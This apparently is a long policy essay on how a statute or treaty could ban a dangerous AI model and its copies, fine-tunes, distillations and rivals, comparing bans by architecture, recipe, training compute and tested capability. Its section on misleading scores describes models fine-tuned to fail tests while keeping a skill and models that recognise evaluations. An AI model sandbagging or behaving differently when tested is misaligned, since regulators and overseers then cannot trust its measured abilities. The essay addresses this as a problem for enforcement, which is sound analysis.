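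A ban on a single feature would be far too broad. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka classified 138 models by how they handle attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Of these, 96 use grouped-query attention or something close to it, including Google's Gemma 3 270M, which is small enough to run on a phone. Another 36 use the type found in DeepSeek-V3.

Architecture is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A model with M's architecture but random weights would produce gibberish. Even trained models with the same architecture can differ a lot. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had released six models on the V3 architecture by mid-2025. They ranged from the original general-purpose model to the reasoning model R1.

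A direct descendant can also have a different architecture. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and converting 24 of its 93 layers to another kind of attention. A ban on K3's architecture would not cover K3.1 Pro. Someone could also disguise M without any training. In most current language models, each layer adds its output to what it received, so an extra layer whose output weights are all zero adds nothing. Inserting such a layer into M would leave its answers unchanged, but its architecture would no longer match the statute.

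### What counts as the same recipe

A recipe does more than an architecture to determine a model's abilities, but it has many more parts. To repeat M's training exactly, F's maker would need the same data in the same order, and the same code, scale, settings and random starting numbers. Similar abilities don't require an exact repeat, so the drafter has to decide which parts must match for the ban to apply.

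In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tsinghua University, describe training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on consumer graphics cards. Training took 17.6 days and cost about $6,900 in computing. The model averaged 57.8 across 15 tests, compared with 55.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and 60.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Alibaba withheld its exact training data, so Luo and colleagues chose their own data and training methods instead of rerunning Alibaba's recipe. They borrowed the architecture of a later model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one small change. Their model, Puro-2B, solved 31% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, while Qwen3-1.7B solved 51%, so nearly the same architecture gave quite different abilities. Puro-2B is therefore closer to G than to F, although it isn't a clean example of independent retraining because its data includes synthetic text. But the team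 published its data, code and settings, so anyone with $6,900 can now make Puro-2B's equivalent of F.

Luo and colleagues also trained several versions from the same starting checkpoint and pool of data. The version trained on shuffled data scored 56.0. Putting the better data later raised this to 57.2, and averaging several late checkpoints from a modified final stage raised it to 57.8. If a law had banned the best version's recipe by listing every setting, someone could have shuffled the data and lawfully made a model that scored 1.8 points lower.

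A drafter could list only the general features of the recipe, such as the proportions of web text, code and mathematics. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose developers changed their data sources partway through training but kept the proportions the same. The drafter would have to say whether the recipe had stayed the same. If it had, the ban could also cover a developer who happened to choose the same proportions for a harmless model.

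Recipes also change during training. The open research project Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model largely with the recipe it had used for an 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the recipe worked at the larger size, but training became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000, and the developers had to intervene. F's maker would probably have to make similar repairs. If every repair exempted F from the ban, even someone trying to follow M's recipe faithfully could end up with a lawful model.

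Small teams can manage large training runs. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that one person kept Marin's run going on most days. Computing power is a bigger obstacle for F. Even at Puro-2B's price per operation, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $120 million. A ban on running M's recipe at full scale would therefore restrict only governments and well-funded companies, at least at first. Investigators would need training records to enforce it, because a finished model's weights don't reveal the recipe.

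### Independent creation in intellectual property law

Someone who independently creates the same work as somebody else does not infringe copyright. The copyright owner has to prove copying, often by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something similar. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but composed it anew would be an author. Trade secret law also allows independent invention, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974).

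Patent law is stricter, because someone who makes a patented device infringes the patent even if they invented the device themselves and had never heard of the patent. People who were already using the invention commercially have a limited defence. But a patent must include claims that define what it covers, and the patent office publishes them. In *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014), the Supreme Court required claims to be clear enough for skilled readers to determine the invention's scope with "reasonable certainty".

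Under a lineage ban, as in copyright, independent creation is a complete defence. A design ban is more like a patent, because F's maker would be liable even without any contact with M. Punishing them would be unfair unless the statute defined the banned design as exactly as a patent claim defines an invention.

Such a patent claim is also hard to make both exact and difficult to evade. If a claim on DeepSeek-V3 specified 256 experts, K2, which has 384, would fall outside its literal wording. The patent's owner could invoke the doctrine of equivalents, under which a claim can also cover a product that differs only insubstantially from what it describes. Deciding whether a difference is insubstantial takes much the same judgement as deciding what counts as "slight modifications" under the Columbus gun ordinance. The uncertainty is easier to accept in patent law because infringing a patent is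 not a crime in the United States.

Drafters should also copy the way patent examiners reject claims that cover something already known. A legislature could check a proposed definition against the configuration files of existing lawful models. For M's architecture, it would probably find that a narrow definition was easy to evade and a broad one covered dozens of harmless models.

M's recipe is already public, so a statute could describe it precisely without revealing anything new. If the recipe were secret, readers could learn how to make M from a precise published ban, but an unpublished ban couldn't fairly bind people who had no way to read it.

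### A list of permitted techniques

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body would keep a list of approved methods, and any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only those. The treaty therefore doesn't have to describe dangerous methods. It defines methods broadly, to include architectures, optimizers (the rules for adjusting weights), ways of selecting or generating data, and ways of dividing the work between chips. It leaves out prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights.

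Before such a run, the developer would submit the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would check at the data centre that the code used only approved techniques, and the run could not start without their written approval. The technical body would also approve some small changes in advance, which would help with repairs like Marin's.

The draft treaty bans the largest training runs outright, so F would be illegal whatever methods it used. The list of permitted techniques is meant for smaller runs, where a better method might give a developer M's abilities for much less computation. Puro-2B took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, so its team would have needed approval. Its optimizer is a variant of the existing optimizer Muon, and the inspectors would have had to decide whether approval of Muon covered the variant. With a list of permitted techniques, inspectors must still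 judge small changes, but the developer has to get their decision before training starts.

Under a blacklist, every technique, including a new one, is legal until officials name it, and people can learn from the list which methods are worth trying. A whitelist prohibits new methods in large runs by default, so the regulator does not have to predict them, but harmless methods also have to wait for approval. That delay may be justified if a missed discovery could be catastrophic, as Scher and colleagues believe, but it would be excessive for a legislature worried only about M.

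Another weakness of approving techniques one at a time is that their effects depend on how developers combine them. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, averaging checkpoints lowered the score by 0.4 points when the data was shuffled, but raised it by 0.7 points when the better data came later and the final stage used a constant step size. Both effects are small, but an examiner who tested averaging only with shuffled data would have concluded that it didn't help.

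The list is usable only because inspectors would see a run before it started, so a ban on possession could not rely on it.

### Restricting research

A whitelist limits what developers can use in large runs, but they could still invent and test new methods in small ones. The draft therefore also restricts research that would significantly raise general capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed, as well as research on methods for training outside monitored facilities and on the design of better AI chips. Officials would class each restricted activity as either "controlled", which they would monitor, or "banned". Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund it, teach it or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

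*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no whitelist in its training rules but restricts more research than Scher and colleagues' version. The restricted research includes any improvement to frontier training methods that makes AI development more efficient, and training methods optimized for consumer hardware. Puro-2B would probably fall under both categories. Under Scher and colleagues' version, its status would depend on whether its savings were "dramatic". The Puro team estimates that its data ordering and checkpoint averaging made training 2.4 times as cost-efficient as its standard schedule with shuffled data.

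This example also shows why critics would worry about the effect on ordinary research. Researchers often have to try a method to find out whether it improves a model, so they may not know in advance whether a project is legal. Cautious universities would avoid the whole area, which could include useful work. For example, Luo and colleagues studied how the order of training data affects a model after fine-tuning, which they could do only because they controlled the full training process.

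Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that a limit on computation would eventually fail if researchers kept finding ways to need less of it. They cite an estimate that the transformer architecture, used in most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Under their draft, officials would answer researchers' questions about what was legal and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. This would protect people who made honest mistakes, but researchers who had to ask permission would probably still abandon some harmless projects.

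### Free speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing methods or code would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated posting encryption software online as an export that could require a licence. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he wrote. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government then relaxed its rules and the full court never decided the question.

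Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs.

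These cases leave some room to restrict training code that someone could run to reproduce M. They offer much less support for banning a paper or lecture that explains the method in English, because the harm would come from readers learning the idea. A treaty would not change this, since it can't override the First Amendment.

Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, whether such restrictions are constitutional remains unresolved. The case is also a poor precedent for M, because M's recipe is already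 public.

A ban on running M's recipe would be much easier to defend than a ban on publishing it, because training a model is mainly conduct rather than speech. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb while knowing they intend to use it in a violent federal crime. A legislature could add a similar, narrow offence for knowingly helping with a banned training run. It could cover an engineer who helped F's maker repeat M's training, while leaving researchers free to publish and discuss the recipe.

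## Banning by amount of training compute

A limit on training compute would cover F without describing M's design or recipe. The drafter only has to choose a maximum number of operations. M's training took 3 × 10²⁶. Anyone planning a comparable model can estimate its training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and check beforehand whether the run would be legal.

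### Why lawmakers count operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas the number of training operations can be known in advance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to the chips.

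The count also correlates with ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. They then looked at families of models whose developer had used the same recipe at different sizes, and modelled the relationship like this:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k averages 0.168, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5. A compute limit is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a limit on general ability while b stays constant, but b soon changes.

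Training compute does not measure what a model learned. A developer who used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on sheet music would break a compute ban just as F's maker would.

### California's count

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates but does not ban models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) reports that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

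M and C are both far above the threshold. C's maker used only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the cumulative total, including M's training, is 3.03 × 10²⁶. A ban should cover C because C inherits M's abilities.

Counting the base model's compute toward a fine-tuned model has stranger results in a reporting law than in a ban. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and earns more than the $500 million a year at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might become a "frontier developer" without doing anything to advance AI. Neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check whether it had become one, because Alibaba has not disclosed its compute figures. But if California ignored the base model's compute, companies such as Cursor or Character.AI could offer models close to the frontier with little oversight.

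Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. This compromise wouldn't work for a ban on M, because C is equally dangerous whichever company made it.

### The rescinded export rule

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, used the same threshold. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

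This export rule was closer to a ban on M than SB 53 is, because it restricted what people could do with a finished model. It exempted published weights, which makes sense for exports because anyone abroad can download them. In a ban, the same exemption would make the models that are easiest to get legal.

An exemption for published weights also has to specify whether a published model's training compute counts towards models made from it. Suppose M's developer had published M, and a company then made C from it and kept C private. If M's compute counts towards C, a single step of fine-tuning turns an exempt model into a restricted one. If it doesn't, C's total is 3 × 10²⁴, and the law doesn't restrict what the company does with C, even though C is private and at least as capable as M.

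### A treaty that bans training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets three thresholds. The costs below are based on the same chip prices as the earlier estimates for E and M.

| Training compute | Cost | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | banned |
| above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | $140,000 | banned |
| above 10²² FLOP | $14,000 | needs approval and monitoring |

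Scher and colleagues set these limits low because better training methods could make smaller runs more powerful. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap dozens of large warships. They also think a number leaves less to argue about than a description would, as with the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union put on underground nuclear tests in 1974.

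Existing models have a lower limit because many of them are already public. Scher and colleagues think governments can still stop large modifications to these models.

The draft also addresses some ways of manipulating the count. It converts operations to a standard 16-bit format, but uses the raw number if that is higher, so a developer can't reduce the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. It treats anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended. The treaty's technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could presumably exempt the sheet-music model.

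These rules apply to training, which the draft defines as optimising a model's parameters by a learning or search method. As with any ban on training alone, people could go on making and using A, B and D. C's fine-tuning used thirty times the compute limit for existing models, so it would be illegal.

E's training run took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the monitoring threshold but well below the ban. Generating E's training text took far more, but the treaty's limits don't cover that compute because it was used to run M, not to train a model. (The EU's rules would count it.) E's maker would still need approval, and inspectors could refuse it if they saw that the training data came from M.

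The table compares the draft with a hypothetical ban on possessing any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, counted cumulatively as in SB 53:

| Successor | Ban on possession above 10²⁶ FLOP | Draft treaty's limits on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, exact copy | covered | not covered |
| B, quantized copy | covered | not covered |
| C, fine-tune | covered | banned |
| D, merge | covered if M's compute counts in full | not covered |
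| E, distilled student | not covered | allowed if inspectors approve |
| F, new run of the recipe | covered | banned |
| G, different design | covered only above 10²⁶ | banned above 10²⁴ |

The possession ban looks better in this table, but it would also cover every lawful model of M's size.

The draft sets its limits per training run, and its articles on training leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model count together. C's maker could try to split the fine-tuning into 300 runs of 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval. The treaty's chip rules would make this slow, because any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about a week for 10²² FLOP, so all 300 runs would take about six years.

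### Reaching the same ability with less training

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ways to get more ability out of a model without crossing a compute threshold. Besides distillation, they examined fine-tuning, model expansion and using more compute when the model runs. They were writing about the EU's AI Act and an American executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

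The executive order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted toward the compute threshold. A developer could have stopped just below the threshold and continued the training as "fine-tuning". Counting all fine-tuning would close this gap, but Pistillo and Villalobos worried about the burden, since fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute and tens of thousands of people do it. They wanted to count it only when it was large enough to detectably improve the model's general ability.

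To find that point, they used results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The loss of comparable models varied by about 1%, so a reduction of 2% would be statistically significant. In the Chinchilla results, loss falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15. The compute needed for a 2% reduction is therefore:

(1 / 0.98)^(1/0.15) = 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. They would add up the compute from successive rounds of fine-tuning and count the total once it passed 15% of the original training compute.

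For M, 15% is 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifteen times what C's maker used. The rule might identify developers who are really training a new general-purpose model. But it would be a poor way to decide which changes matter under a ban, because an average loss, like a sum of broad capability scores, can hide a narrow dangerous skill. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute.

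Model expansion means training a small model and using its weights as part of a larger one. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this reduced training compute by 20 to 76% in the experiments they reviewed. At 76%, someone could match M with 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below 10²⁶. Counting the small model's training might not push the total over 10²⁶, since in one experiment it took only 1% of the total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the American threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁵ to be cautious.

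The 76% figure comes from a small image-recognition model. The same method saved 60% on a small GPT model and 39% on BERT, an older language model. All three are thousands of times smaller than M, so the savings may not be the same at M's size.

Developers can also use more compute when a model runs, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per request can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

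By this estimate, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match M if its user paid for the extra computation. Such a model would normally need about a tenth of M's compute per request, so matching M would cost 10 to 100 times as much per answer as running M. Pistillo and Villalobos think the expense may deter companies. The expense would matter less to someone who needed only a few dangerous answers.

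One proposal is to convert the extra running compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 1,000 times the usual compute per request would count as a 10²⁶ model. The same file could then be legal or illegal depending on how much compute its owner used per request. The rule could work for a company that runs a model as a service, since the company controls the settings, but it would make little sense as a rule about who may possess the weights. *Beyond Training* reports that none of the existing EU, US and UK thresholds it reviewed counted running compute.

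### How progress erodes a fixed number

Repeating M's recipe unchanged always takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but better methods reduce the compute needed for M's abilities. If that compute falls by a constant factor each year, the time until it drops below a threshold is:

years = ln(3 × 10²⁶ / threshold) / ln(yearly factor)

Many proposals use an older estimate of 3 for the factor. Ho and colleagues estimate that it is about 6. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, and converted this into compute as e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. They left out distilled models, so this rate does not include the savings from training on a stronger model's outputs.

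| Threshold | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | 7 months | 3 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²² FLOP | 9.4 years | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

The last column is there because the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate for only three families of Meta's Llama models. The first two families imply factors of about 4 to 5, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the researchers don't know why. They also didn't have enough data to check their assumption that progress is equally fast at every scale. The dates in the table are therefore rough, but even in the slowest column, a threshold of 10²⁶ would be useless against M's abilities within a year.

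Chips get cheaper as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a model with M's abilities from $417 million to about $460,000 in five years.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already excludes some leading models from its definition of a frontier model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026).

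backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The post reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the models did not owe their abilities to a large uncounted stage of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" and that its strongest models may well be above 10²⁶. That is a fair correction. The disclosure is a bigger problem for SB 53 than for the draft treaty, whose limit is a hundred times lower.

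### Changing the threshold

A law can provide for updates to its compute threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change SB 53's definitions so that they keep covering models at the frontier. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so.

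Regulators who want to cover only the leading developers may want to raise the compute threshold. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold tenfold. A ban on M's abilities would have to lower the threshold. A legislature therefore shouldn't tie such a ban to SB 53's definition and assume that California's updates will keep it current, because those updates could raise the threshold.

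A falling threshold would soon cover models that can't do what M does. If the threshold started at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fell sixfold a year, it would reach 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took twice that much, so it would be above the new threshold even though its developer used older, less efficient methods. A ban on possession would then criminalize keeping an old model that was weaker than many legal ones.

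A drafter could avoid this by applying the threshold that was in force when training started. This rule would be easy to apply in a ban on training, and it would give developers fair warning. It wouldn't help someone who downloaded a model without knowing how much compute was used to train it or when training started.

The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Speed is useful because a new method could suddenly cut the compute needed for M's abilities. But the limit could change while a developer is halfway through an expensive training run, so a criminal law would need a rule for runs already under way.

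According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early version of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This threshold would have kept up with better training methods without new legislation. But developers would have had to predict a model's benchmark scores to know whether the law applied, which would have given up the main advantage of counting operations. The legislature replaced the threshold with a fixed number.

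### Slowing the research

The alternative to lowering the threshold is to slow the rise of b, as the draft treaty's research restrictions are meant to do. The restrictions could make a large difference without stopping all research. If they cut the yearly gain in b from sixfold to 1.5-fold, training a model with M's abilities would still require more than 10²⁴ FLOP for 14 years instead of 3.2.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting how much compute AI companies can use to improve capabilities, including for experiments. Work that needs little compute would count for little under their definition. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. This is less intrusive than banning research topics, because officials wouldn't have to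 decide which ideas people may study or publish. However, a company could still discover a more efficient method in an experiment that uses little compute. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

### Using compute only as a first filter

*Beyond Training* concludes that training compute is useful for finding models that might be dangerous but can't be the whole basis for regulating them. A ban could likewise treat a large training run as a reason to examine the model rather than as an offence. The sheet-music model would then only have to pass a test.

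A filter still misses any model below its compute threshold. The threshold would have to be under 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to catch E, which would leave many more models to examine. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2024, but hundreds of models above 10²³ and even more above 10²².

The regulator would also need to know about the training runs. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers to report their own compute and had no independent way to check. Cloud companies' billing records could help immediately. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their training. Chips that count their own operations would be harder to evade, but they would take 18 months to 4 years to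 develop and another 4 years to become common enough.

Training F takes about 208 million chip-hours, so billing records would be enough to reveal it. But a developer could train E in about five weeks on 16 H100s it already owned, and no cloud company would have a record of the training.

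## Banning by measured capability

G's developers used none of M's weights or outputs, and G has a different design and recipe. They may also have used too little compute to cross any threshold. All that G shares with M is what it can do, so a ban that covers G has to test for that. It would take this form:

A model is prohibited if it scores at least *s* on test *T* when an examiner follows procedure *P*.

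Suppose the legislature banned model M because it gives expert help with a dangerous kind of laboratory work. The test T might be 200 tasks from that field, and the threshold score s might be 50%. The procedure P would fix everything else that affects the score, such as the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. If M and another model, G, both score 70%, both are illegal.

The examiner applies the same test to A to F and doesn't need to know how they were made, much as some drug laws cover any substance with a given effect on the body. C is illegal unless its fine-tuning removed the skill, and E is illegal only if it learned the skill. A harmless translation tool made from M is legal without a special exemption, and so is a huge model trained on sheet music.

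### Fixed and moving standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission expects this level to change over time. A changing standard suits a law that gives extra duties to the leading companies. In a ban, it would make M legal once the most advanced models surpassed it, even though M would be as dangerous as before. And if a ban removed the most advanced models and the law then stopped counting them, the next best would become the most advanced and would be illegal too.

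The Commission does not list the abilities that make a model "general-purpose", because it considers a precise list infeasible. Instead, it treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. A ban aimed at one dangerous skill would need a much shorter list of abilities.

The early draft of California's SB 1047 set a fixed standard by measuring models against one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. But Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2024, so a court would have had to compare the defendant's model with one that no one was known to have built. The draft also referred only to "benchmarks commonly used" for general performance, and a model could match the hypothetical one on some benchmarks but not others. A drafter who wants a fixed standard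 should base it on a real model, such as M, and have the regulator keep a copy.

The first article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids developing artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. M could be extremely dangerous and still fall outside this definition if people were better at one kind of task. An examiner also could not test every cognitive task. The treaty's working rules therefore limit compute and research, and the definition mostly serves to explain their purpose.

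### Predicting a score before training

A ban on training would have to rely on a prediction of the model's capabilities, because the finished model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Scher and colleagues consider such predictions too unreliable.

Researchers can predict some scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law if developers keep the number of training tokens per parameter constant. A power law of this kind has the form:

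−ln(accuracy) = A / computeᵅ

A developer can estimate A and α from small training runs. If a model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 50% and one trained with 10²³ scores 60%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side of the formula by 0.74. The formula then predicts scores of 69% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 76% at 10²⁵.

The Commission already accepts forecasts like this when a provider argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. But they work only if the larger model is trained in much the same way as the small ones. Popular benchmarks contain many tasks that small models can partly do, but if every small model scores zero on T, there is no trend to extrapolate. The developer also chooses which small runs to show. A regulator could reasonably refuse permission for a run because of a high forecast, but a low forecast would be weak evidence that the run was safe.

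### Sampling error

Suppose D, the merge that is one-fifth M, completes 108 of the 200 tasks, or 54%. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that the legislature is worried about, the standard error is:

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 200) = 0.035

The 95% interval for D's score runs from about 47% to 61%, so the test can't establish whether D is above or below the 50% line. A model that could do exactly half of such tasks would score 54% or more about one time in seven, which is far too often to support a criminal conviction. M and G are easier cases because the interval around 70% runs from 64% to 76%, all of it above the line.

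The regulator could use more tasks, and would need about 600 to distinguish a score of 54% from 50%. Or the law could ban a model only if its whole confidence interval lies above 50%, which on 200 tasks means a score of at least 57%. This would protect people with borderline models but leave some dangerous models legal.

The law also has to limit retesting. If D's true success rate is 54%, it has about an 11% chance of scoring below 50% on a fresh set of 200 tasks. Someone who could submit D for ten separate tests and keep only the lowest score would have about a 70% chance of getting it cleared. The examiner should combine the results of all the tests instead.

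Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the uncertainty. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale, using a method from Ho and colleagues. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the notes on the method, explains that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year, so the interval covers about five months of progress.

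Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving. It matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. But a general index may not do that reliably, because a model with a lower total score can still be better at dangerous laboratory work.

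### Scores that mislead the examiner

Under a capability ban, developers would want low scores instead of the usual high ones. The maker of C could fine-tune it to fail the tasks in T while leaving the underlying skill almost intact. A model may also behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs than before that the model could recognise an evaluation.

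An examiner can respond by briefly training the model on similar tasks to bring out hidden abilities, for example when the holder of a descendant of M says the dangerous skill is gone. P would have to specify how much training, because enough training would teach the skill to a model that never had it. The result also depends on how good the examiner is, so a second examiner with a better method might get 60% from a model the first scored at 40%.

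Scores can also be too high. If T's answers leak onto the web, a developer may train on them by accident and produce a model that has memorised the test but can't do new tasks of the same kind. Publishing T would make this more likely, and would show evaders exactly which tasks a model has to fail. But if T is secret, nobody can check a model in advance. The regulator could publish P and some sample tasks, and draw the tasks for each examination from a large secret pool. Developers would then know what kind of ability was illegal, but not their model's exact score.

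### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that every AI company could use for limits they agreed on together. A drafter could borrow it for a legal prohibition. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by their perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

To measure it, a tester takes text that the model hasn't seen and calculates the same loss as for a student trained on text: the average of −ln q, where q is the model's probability for the token that actually came next. Then:

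perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 a score of roughly 0.99, while its latest models score below 0.8. These scores are on the loss scale, since perplexity can't be less than 1.

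Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post doesn't give the first limit, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty.

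One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a training compute limit is that it would count improvements in training methods. If a better method produces a stronger pretrained model with the same compute, the model will have lower perplexity, but its training compute will be unchanged.

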